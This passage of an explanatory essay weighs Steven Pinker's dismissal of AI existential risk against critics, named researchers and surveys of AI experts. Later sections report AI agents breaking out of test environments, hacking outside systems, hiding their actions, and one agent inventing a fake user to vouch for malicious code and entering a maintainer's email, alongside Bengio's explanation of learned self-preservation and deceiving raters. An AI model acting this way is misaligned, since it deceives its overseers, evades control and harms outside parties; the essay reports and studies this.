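# Steven Pinker's Dismissal of AI Existential Risk and the Reply from Expert Opinion

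## Pinker's argument and his claim that most experts agree

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he used long-term data on health, wealth, safety and knowledge to argue that life has improved enormously since the Enlightenment and can keep improving. His chapter "Existential Threats" addresses the worry that a single catastrophe could erase those gains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Pinker accepted that nuclear war and climate change are serious dangers, though solvable ones. He did not think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was a comparable danger, and he wrote that most experts on the subject were not seriously worried about it.

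Critics therefore attacked Pinker's reasons and also pointed to eminent AI researchers who are worried. Pinker replied that they were appealing to authority, which means citing someone's opinion as support for a claim. That is a fallacy when the speaker treats the opinion as proof, or when the person cited lacks the relevant expertise. Deference, which means adjusting one's own belief towards what better-informed people believe, is harder to fault, and most of us defer in this way whenever we see a doctor.

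Pinker has set out his view several times with few changes. The earliest full version is *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge. The book's passage on AI also appeared in *Popular Science* as *We're told to fear robots* (2018). A year later he reworked the material into *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* for the collection *Possible Minds*.

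### Why Pinker thinks the danger is imaginary

Pinker was answering two fears. One is that a machine far cleverer than people will seize power because it wants power. The other is that such a machine, though it doesn't want power, will sacrifice everything else people care about to pursue a badly stated goal that someone gave it. Researchers call the work of preventing such accidents value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it.

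Pinker argues that an intelligent machine need not be power-hungry. He defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process that bundled reasoning with appetites for rank and resources. A machine designed by engineers has no such ancestry, and could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, ingenious creatures who barbecue themselves for people to eat. In the Edge essay, Pinker attributed the assumption that AI would seek power to "a parochial alpha-male psychology", and he found it telling that so few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines". The chapter adds a comparison with jet aircraft, which outfly eagles, though nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle.

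Many of those who worry about AI agree that intelligence and goals are separate, but they worry about what a system would do to achieve its goals. A system with almost any final goal, whether curing a disease or making paper clips, will do better at it with more resources and if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if it has no desire to dominate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument about instrumental goals, which a system adopts as means to something else. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recalled explaining it on a panel in Brussels in October 2017 and hearing Pinker make the mistake he had tried to prevent minutes later. This is Häggström's own account, and he was by then a harsh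 critic of Pinker. Still, Pinker's chapter, which came out a few months after the panel, explains why a machine would not want to dominate people for its own sake and says little about domination as a means.

Pinker also denied that intelligence is a single substance that people have more of than animals and that machines might someday have more of than people. He called it "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a set of separate abilities, each with its own knowledge of how to reach some goal in some domain. He argued that gaining knowledge requires forming explanations and testing them against the world, and that faster chips don't make the events being tested happen any sooner. He therefore saw no prospect of "foom", the slang term for a machine that redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and soon becomes impossible to stop.

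The point about testing is the stronger of the two, since even a perfectly general intelligence would have to wait for its experiments to finish. The point about gadgets is easier to dispute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (2018), although he admired the book and thought other dangers much more imminent than AI. He granted that minds contain many special-purpose modules, but argued that there is also general problem-solving ability, which Isaac Newton had more of than most people and any person has more of than a chicken. Aaronson saw no reason to think that Newton, whose brain had to fit through a birth canal, came anywhere near the physical limit.

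Pinker argued that even a machine that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent program instantly works out how to build a better processor for itself. Someone would still have to manufacture the processor in a plant that needs enormous energy, imported materials and tightly controlled air, and that would take time and many people. Pinker accepted that one can imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, always on and impossible to tamper with, and his advice was not to build one.

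Aaronson thought a mammoth could have dismissed the first humans in the same way, as clever but small, slow and unarmed. The mammoth would have been right in the short term. The comparison suggests that Pinker's argument is good against a quick takeover but weaker against one that lasts decades, during which people might hand over factories and power stations to AI because it was profitable. Aaronson answered the suggestion that people could simply not build such an AI by pointing out that people built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that software is far easier to copy than a bomb.

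Pinker was most scornful of the accident scenarios. In one, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a machine told to make paper clips turns all reachable matter into paper clips, including people. In a third, a machine told to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker called these stories self-refuting because they make incompatible assumptions about both the designers and the machine. The designers must be gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine must be brilliant enough to transmute elements but still misunderstand its instructions. Pinker wrote that the ability to balance conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence". He said the same of the ability to understand what a speaker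 intends, and added that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by pulling out a pistol only in a television comedy.

Most of the disagreement depends on this point, and Aaronson found the weakness in Pinker's argument. Pinker had said that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If so, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else, just as clever people have used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. Pinker therefore also has to claim that engineers will give the machine the right goals and will notice in time if they have not.

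Pinker's 2019 essay gives his argument real support from the history of engineering safety. He noted that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the designs and the rules. In his view, people who predict AI disaster ignore this history and assume that engineers will hand control of the physical world to an untested machine. In 2015 he had compared the necessary precautions to those that go into food processors and table saws, with people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This is a serious argument based on a long record, but the record consists of accidents that most people survived and could learn from, and most people would not survive an existential catastrophe.

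Pinker distrusted the whole style of reasoning behind these warnings as well as their particular premises. He wrote that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower, and anxiety", and he feared that exotic scenarios would divert these from real dangers. The philosopher Émile P. Torres quoted the passage in order to attack it in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019). Pinker also distrusted probabilities assigned to unprecedented events. Nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the disasters, so he considered a stated probability of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Torres reproduced those lines too, in a longer commentary, *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter "Existential Threats"*. Pinker had not softened by March 2023, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution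 printed his complaint that believers in the AI threat start from a couple of assumptions and then pile one dubious assumption on another (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023).

### What he said about the experts

These arguments don't depend on anyone's endorsement, but Pinker appealed to expert opinion before making them. He named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the "smart people" who take the danger seriously, then wrote that the smart people who "aren't losing sleep" include "most experts in artificial intelligence and most experts in human intelligence".

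Pinker supports the sentence with an endnote. In the part Torres quoted, he names "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI poses the threat of "an existential catastrophe". One of them was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told Torres by email that this mischaracterised him. In January 2019 the biologist Jerry Coyne asked Pinker about Torres's article and posted the answer on his blog, *Why Evolution Is True*, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker wrote there that the AI threat is "completely hypothetical, and dismissed by most AI researchers", and that the book provides "a list and the results of a survey". The survey was probably the one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who glossed the worst outcome their respondents could choose as "existential catastrophe".

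Pinker's wording became stronger between the book and the letter. A person can think a disaster quite possible and still not worry about it, either because it seems far off or because somebody else is working on it, but dismissing a threat means thinking it hardly possible. A survey could therefore confirm the milder statement and contradict the stronger one. Pinker also writes in the chapter that many AI researchers are annoyed by the latest hype, but that remark concerns how soon human-level machines will arrive and has no direct bearing on whether they would be dangerous.

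Pinker's use of a survey here is also somewhat awkward. If a probability for an unprecedented event only expresses someone's confidence, then a poll of researchers about machines that do not yet exist only measures their confidence, even when the majority is reassuring. In the Edge essay, he had put "experts" in quotation marks and recalled how often they are wrong about technology, sometimes ruling out advances that soon happened and sometimes predicting ones that never did, such as nuclear-powered cars.

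Pinker was the first to appeal to expert opinion in the dispute over *Enlightenment Now*, though lists of worried researchers had circulated before the book. He published his list and his survey result in early 2018, and Torres's criticisms followed later that year and in January 2019. In answering them, Pinker complained of "appeals to the authority of the people he agrees with". In the same paragraph, he contrasted the AI threat with climate change, which he called real and "accepted by 97% of climate scientists". Pinker's own appeal to experts doesn't refute his other arguments, but it means that a critic who counts experts is checking a factual claim he made.

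### The premises that time has tested

Some of Pinker's 2018 claims were about the state of the field and can be checked. The clearest example is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Pinker wrote, "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI", and said this was because it would be commercially dubious and the concept is "barely coherent".

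In November 2017, a few months before the book came out, Seth Baum counted 45 active projects to build artificial general intelligence, most of them in universities or companies, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). They included DeepMind, which Google had bought for £400 million in 2014; OpenAI, which had pledges of $1 billion; and MicroPsi, which was at Harvard, Pinker's university. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he cited Pinker's sentence as an example of a clearly false statement, though he allowed that the words "as far as I know" might well be true.

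Baum counted generously, including the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain that did not describe itself as AGI research. But DeepMind and OpenAI did say they were aiming for AGI, and those two are enough to refute Pinker's claim. If anything, Baum's total was too low. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* used better search methods, raised the 2017 figure to 70, and found 72 projects active in 2020.

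The existence of AGI projects doesn't show that they will succeed or that success would be dangerous. Pinker's objection that the concept of AGI is incoherent holds up better, but mainly against the version he chose, an AGI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". Baum's definition, AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, is much more modest. The projects most weaken Pinker's assurance that there is plenty of time. In 2015 he had written that the economic motivation to duplicate the human mind would probably never appear, that progress was "hype-defyingly slow", and that there was therefore a long time to plan. Well-funded companies were already trying to build AGI. In his 2019 essay, Pinker dropped the sentence about projects and kept only a doubt, in brackets, about whether the concept is coherent.

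Pinker described AI programs as idiot savants, each with "little ability to leap to problems it was not set up to solve". This was a fair description of the captioning and game-playing systems of the time, but it does not fit the language models of 2026, a single one of which can write software, prove theorems and discuss a contract. These models are also good at working out what a speaker means by a loose request, which lends some support to his claim that a capable machine would be. Aaronson's objection leaves open whether a system then acts on what it has understood.

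Finally, Pinker observed that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", and in 2019 he repeated this as obvious. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside computer systems during security tests. These incidents count more against Pinker's confidence in testing than against his argument about motives. He had assumed that engineers would find a system's faults before it could do any harm outside, but this harm happened during the tests. His argument about motives is unaffected, since the models were pursuing tasks that people had set them and showed no desire for power. The break-ins were also not a takeover of the lab, and they came nowhere near threatening human survival.

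## The researchers named against Pinker: Russell, Alexander's list, Bengio and Hinton

Pinker was repeating a familiar reassurance when he wrote that most experts weren't losing sleep. By the spring of 2015 Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced alarm about AI, and several outlets had answered that real AI researchers did not share it. *Popular Science* ran one such article, and the website Fusion ran another about Andrew Ng, who was building AI for the Chinese search company Baidu. On Marginal Revolution, Ramez Naam, whose processor example Pinker later borrowed, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted researchers who were calm. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that May with *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015).

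### Whom Alexander listed

Alexander complained that these articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Ng and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and never addressed whether anyone in the field disagreed, so he drew up a counter-list. To qualify, a person had to work in AI or machine learning and be either a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. They also needed to have made several strong statements supporting "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the supposed point at which machines start improving themselves and surpass humans. The "and/or" meant that a researcher could qualify by predicting such machines without calling them dangerous.

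Alexander named ten living researchers and two dead ones, and in the passages he quoted, about five of the twelve warned of disaster. Russell wrote that badly aligned machines more capable than humans might cause "species-ending problems". David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario", though he expected early AGI to be safe and a good test bed for later precautions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, but that careful preparation might avert disaster. Alexander included Omohundro for his work on instrumental goals. The fifth, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, presented the singularity as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity in a forthcoming book, according to its publisher's description.

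The others are harder to count against Pinker. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to overtake people by 2050 and welcomed it because he saw them as our evolutionary heirs. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), said that future AIs "will not be under our control" and that ordinary humans would inevitably matter less. He wanted laws and institutions to make this turn out well. Marcus Hutter theorised about a society of competing artificial agents in which an individual life would suddenly be worth less. Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an intelligence explosion within decades and, when asked directly about the danger, said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, offered few opinions beyond saying he was not in the super-optimistic camp.

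The two dead men were Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control eventually, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make. Alexander ends his quotation from Good just before the part that would have helped his case most, Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

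Several people on Alexander's list expected humans to lose their dominant position. Most readers would find that alarming, but predicting it is different from warning about it, so anyone who cites the list as twelve worried experts overstates how worried they were.

### What a hand-picked list can prove

*Popular Science* had written that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Alexander's list refutes that, because it names eminent researchers who were worried. But Pinker's claim is about *most* experts, and no list of names can refute it, because a list doesn't show how many people the compiler left out. Pinker's own list of sceptics has the same defect. Public statements may also be a poor guide to what people think. Russell reported at the time that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern were privately coming to take the issue very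 seriously. If he was right, the lists on both sides missed them.

One of Alexander's readers suggested a different selection effect. People who expect superintelligence may be more likely to go into AI, so their belief in it isn't surprising. Alexander replied that he could accept this from anyone who didn't also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because someone who does both has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader answered that AI researchers and outsiders could both be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it gives equal reason to distrust the unworried researchers whom *Popular Science* and Pinker relied on.

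People who cite the list often leave out what Alexander said after it. He worried that it would suggest a field split into believers and sceptics, which was not his impression. The sceptics he read repeatedly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He thought both camps wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought the stakes were high enough to justify work on even a small chance of disaster. The two camps still disagreed about when to start preparing, which depended largely on whether AI would advance gradually or too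 fast for anyone to respond.

Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, drew the same lesson for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on such risks. This is a friendly reading, since people from the institute had helped Alexander with his article. Still, LeCun's position in 2015, as Alexander described it, is consistent with the book's sentence about experts who aren't losing sleep, but not with the later letter, in which Pinker said that most AI researchers *dismiss* the threat. Someone who had dismissed the threat wouldn't design precautions against it.

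The agreement about bans did not last. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Russell, signed an open letter, later discussed in *Skeptic* magazine, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A pause is milder than a ban, but it goes well beyond having a couple of bright people work on the problem.

Alexander's list, though famous among people who worry about AI, seems to have played little part in the dispute with Pinker. Neither Torres in Salon nor Häggström in his post supporting Torres cites it, and no published reply to Pinker that does has turned up. The expert who mattered in that exchange was Stuart Russell, whom Alexander lists first.

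### The quarrel over Stuart Russell

Pinker lists Russell in the endnote as a public sceptic and also quotes him in the chapter itself. Russell had said that nobody in civil engineering talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker uses the remark to support his view that safety is a normal part of engineering and that AI will be no exception.

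Russell's other statements suggest that he meant the bridge remark less comfortingly, as a description of what AI research ought to become. Civil engineers can take safety for granted because they have a theory of why bridges stand up, and Russell thought his own field had barely begun to ask the equivalent questions. In the passages Alexander had collected three years before the book, Russell complained that AI researchers had worked for over fifty years on the assumption "the more intelligent, the better". He compared controlling AI with containing a fusion reactor, and expected control to become central "as the field matures". His line about species-ending problems was easy to find, since it had appeared on Edge, the website that also published Pinker's essay.

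Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, made the endnote a main point of the Salon article in January 2019. Torres wrote that Russell was one of the most prominent experts warning of the danger, and that listing him as a sceptic was like calling Darwin a creationist. Torres had asked Russell about the passage, and Russell replied that he had seen it and added, "I agree it's an incorrect characterization."

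Pinker defended himself in the letter that Coyne posted on *Why Evolution Is True*. He granted that Russell "does worry" about poorly designed systems, but pointed out that in the same article Russell had written "there are reasons for optimism" and listed five ways people would manage the risks. Pinker saw those five ways as reasons to think the fears were ill-conceived from the start. He accused Russell of "a two-step" common among those who spread fear of AI, in which they first imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. He wrote that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was paper clips, since even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

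This doesn't answer Torres. The endnote made a claim about what Russell believes, and Pinker defended it by arguing that Russell ought to believe something else. Someone can also think a problem is grave and be optimistic about solving it. Pinker could arguably have counted Russell, as an optimist, among the experts who aren't losing sleep. But the endnote called him sceptical that the threat exists, and Russell's own word is better evidence about that than Pinker's inference from his article.

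The two-step charge is more interesting as an argument about AI than as a defence of the endnote. If engineers are certain to build in safeguards because no sensible engineer would leave them out, then a warning that we need them is redundant. Russell argued that nobody yet knew how to build the safeguard. Engineers know how to fit a blade guard to a food processor, but in his view it was still an open research question how to give a very capable machine an objective that stays acceptable however hard the machine pursues it. He and Pinker later debated this directly in a 2020 conversation that the Future of Life Institute published.

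Taking one name off a list doesn't refute a claim about most experts. But Russell wrote the field's standard textbook, so a reader who checked the endnote would have given his name a lot of weight.

### How Bengio and Hinton came round

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Neither was on Alexander's list. Bengio appears in the article only as an unworried voice, when LeCun cites him as having written that "we have quite a bit of time". According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that for most of his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. So neither man shows that Pinker's sentence was wrong when he wrote it, and if anything, in 2018 they were the kind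 of expert Pinker had in mind.

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds publicly in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both gave timing as a reason. Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the risks, as Fourlis (2026) recalls in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Bengio told the US Senate in July that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might be only a few years away. This fits Alexander's account of the field rather well. If the researchers who were calm about AI risk and those who were worried differed mainly about when to prepare, anyone who came to expect such AI much sooner should have joined the worried group.

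In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. At least two people from Pinker's endnote signed it, Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig. Horvitz also signed, as did Aaronson, who in 2018 had considered other dangers much more imminent. LeCun did not sign. At least four of the researchers on Alexander's list did (Russell, Legg, McAllester and Omohundro), and all four had already been warning of disaster in 2015.

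Nobody can consistently sign the statement and dismiss the threat, but signing commits a person to less than one might think, because the statement gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it in good conscience. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, yet the essay *AI Risks* (2023), which appeared on his website, urged readers not to let "apocalyptic prognostications" distract them from more immediate problems. The signatories also chose themselves, so they are no more a representative sample of the field than Alexander's twelve were.

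In late 2025, after GPT-5 had fallen short of its advance publicity, White House advisers declared the "doomers" wrong. The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete interviewed 20 people in AI safety for *MIT Technology Review*, and in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* he reported that most of them had pushed their timelines back slightly but were no less concerned. Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence". Hinton thought the biggest recent change was that people who are "hard to dismiss" had begun to call AI dangerous, and gave the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as an example. Schmidt is an odd example for an argument about expertise, because he made his name running companies.

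By the autumn of 2026 both men wanted controls on AI as well as research. Bengio told a reporter that humanity was losing control of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026)). Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'We're creating alien beings'*.

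### Their reasons in 2026

Bengio published the fuller argument in September 2026. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* tries to explain a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and hidden what they were doing. Developers first train a model to imitate a huge amount of human writing. The people who wrote it were pursuing goals, and the writing is full of self-preservation and control over one's circumstances, so the model picks up those patterns. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour they score highly more likely. One kind rewards the model for completing tasks with software tools, and another rewards it for answers that human raters approve of. The raters can be flattered or deceived, so a model can score well without doing what they would want if they saw everything.

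On Bengio's account, the resulting system behaves as if it were searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals. That leads it to the instrumental goals Omohundro and Bostrom described, such as staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings. He said that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness. He called his explanations hypotheses, and expected the misbehaviour to get worse as models become more capable unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones.

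Pinker's best-known argument is that a machine designed by engineers lacks the evolutionary history that made humans want power. Bengio says a machine could come to behave as though it had that history, either by copying the writing of humans, whom natural selection did shape, or through training that rewards whatever works. Pinker could still reply that engineers are free to train their machines differently. Bengio agrees that the outcome "is not inevitable", but he doubts that companies will change course without effective governance.

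Hinton's stated reason is simpler and starts from a premise that Pinker shares. He said in Toronto in November that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things". Pinker concludes from this that a clever machine needn't want power, while Hinton concludes that it needn't want what is good for us. Hinton also worries about supervision. He could think of few cases in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and he compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult. The comparison assumes that the machine would have purposes of its own, and Bengio tries to explain in his essay where those purposes would come from.

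Hinton had invited Paul Christiano to give the lectures that week. Christiano helped to invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. As evidence that models learn to game their training, Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site, and when the software's maintainer resisted, it created a fake user to vouch for the code. Field adds that the agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

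### LeCun and the case for calm

LeCun blamed the same incidents on bad engineering. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, and in October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought such failures were totally preventable and said that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. In his view, the warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves harmful because they terrify the public for no good reason.

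The diagnosis that the sandboxes were at fault is plausible, and close to Pinker's view that people learn to make machines safe by studying accidents. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but weak sandboxing doesn't explain why an agent invents a fake user to deceive somebody, the behaviour Bengio was trying to account for. An agent that does exactly what its developers asked, but by means they would have forbidden, is roughly what Russell has been warning about since before Pinker's book.

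Much of the rest of LeCun's remarks concerned the people who worry about AI. He called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded" and described effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, as "super toxic". Some of the people he criticised may well have an agenda, as he says, but that has little bearing on whether Bengio has described the training process correctly. Strict regulation would also be costly for LeCun's own company, though one could find some motive for nearly everyone in this dispute.

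The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another of the sceptics in Pinker's endnote, expects people to see existential dangers coming and have time to change course, because the dangers will not be sudden, as *AI Risks* reported in 2023. Alexander had concluded in 2015 that the disagreement came down to whether change would be gradual or sudden. Hinton and Bengio have since taken the opposite view to Brooks. In September 2026 they and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in a paper that once AI systems automate AI research, an intelligence explosion could follow and "the window for action may close" (Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*).

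## What surveys of AI researchers found

Lists and open letters show that some eminent researchers fear AI, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Surveys are better suited to measuring that. In 1972, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where they reported their own survey. Pinker's endnote probably refers to theirs.

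### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist one day and to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

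The answers varied widely between the groups surveyed. People who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24% on average, and people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI put it at 18%. The average was 8% among respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors and 6% among those from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The overall figure of 18% is a poor guide to the views of working AI researchers, since 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The figures of 8% and 6% are more relevant, but they come from only 29 and 26 people.

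Müller and Bostrom reported only averages for this question, which also makes it hard to tell whether anybody dismissed the danger. If one person is certain of catastrophe and twelve rule it out, the average is about 8%, the same as if all thirteen had said 8%.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom worried that people who thought the subject confused would not reply to their survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. They compared these with the rest only on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so the check doesn't show whether the people who stayed silent were less afraid of it.

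### The 2016 survey of conference authors

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, rather than a hand-picked group. Of these, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The results were public months before Pinker's book came out.

They also set a higher bar for HLMI, defining it as the point when unaided machines could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, and the forecast for a 50% chance rose to 122 years. This is a very large framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded.

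Asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 25% to a good one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to one that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The last figure is easy to misread as "5% of experts expect extinction", which would be a much less alarming claim.

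Suppose nine researchers give these chances of an extremely bad outcome: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7%. A third of the group say 10% or more, yet nobody expects the outcome, because nobody thinks it more likely than not. Now suppose nineteen researchers out of twenty say 0% and the last says 100%. The median is zero, although 5% of the experts expect the outcome. Pinker would be right about the second group, since nearly all of them dismiss the threat, but only two people in the first group rule it out.

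Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's Edge essay about badly specified goals and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Of the respondents, 11% said it was not a real problem, 19% said it was real but not important, and 70% thought it was at least moderately important, including 5% who placed it among the most important problems in the field. When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63% said less or much less valuable, and about 8% said more valuable.

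These two results are the most useful in the paper for judging Pinker, because they separate whether there is a danger from whether to do anything about it yet. Most respondents agreed with Russell that there is a danger but saw no urgent need to act on it. That is close to what Scott Alexander had guessed about the field a year earlier. However, 48% thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

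### The later surveys

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents. They ran it again in October 2023, contacting about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, of whom 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results, and a peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but no results from it have been found.

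In 2023 the team asked four questions about the risk. Nearly everyone got the old question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and each person also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team had asked two of those three in 2022, and the third, about the next 100 years, was new.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
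|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | at least 41% |
| The same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | at least 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The bottom row is surprising because people asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI by any route, as also happened in 2022. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning it probably made the danger easier to picture. The "5%" is therefore better read as a rough sign that researchers think the chance is small but real than as a measurement.

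Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, researchers' forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Hinton and Bengio said this kind of change was why they became alarmed, but their colleagues on the whole did not. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the share of researchers giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Support for giving safety research more priority had grown to 70%, but most of that growth came before 2022.

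About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something like human extinction. The respondents also had some sympathy with Pinker's view that machines won't want power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is closer to what Russell fears.

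### Were the questions loaded?

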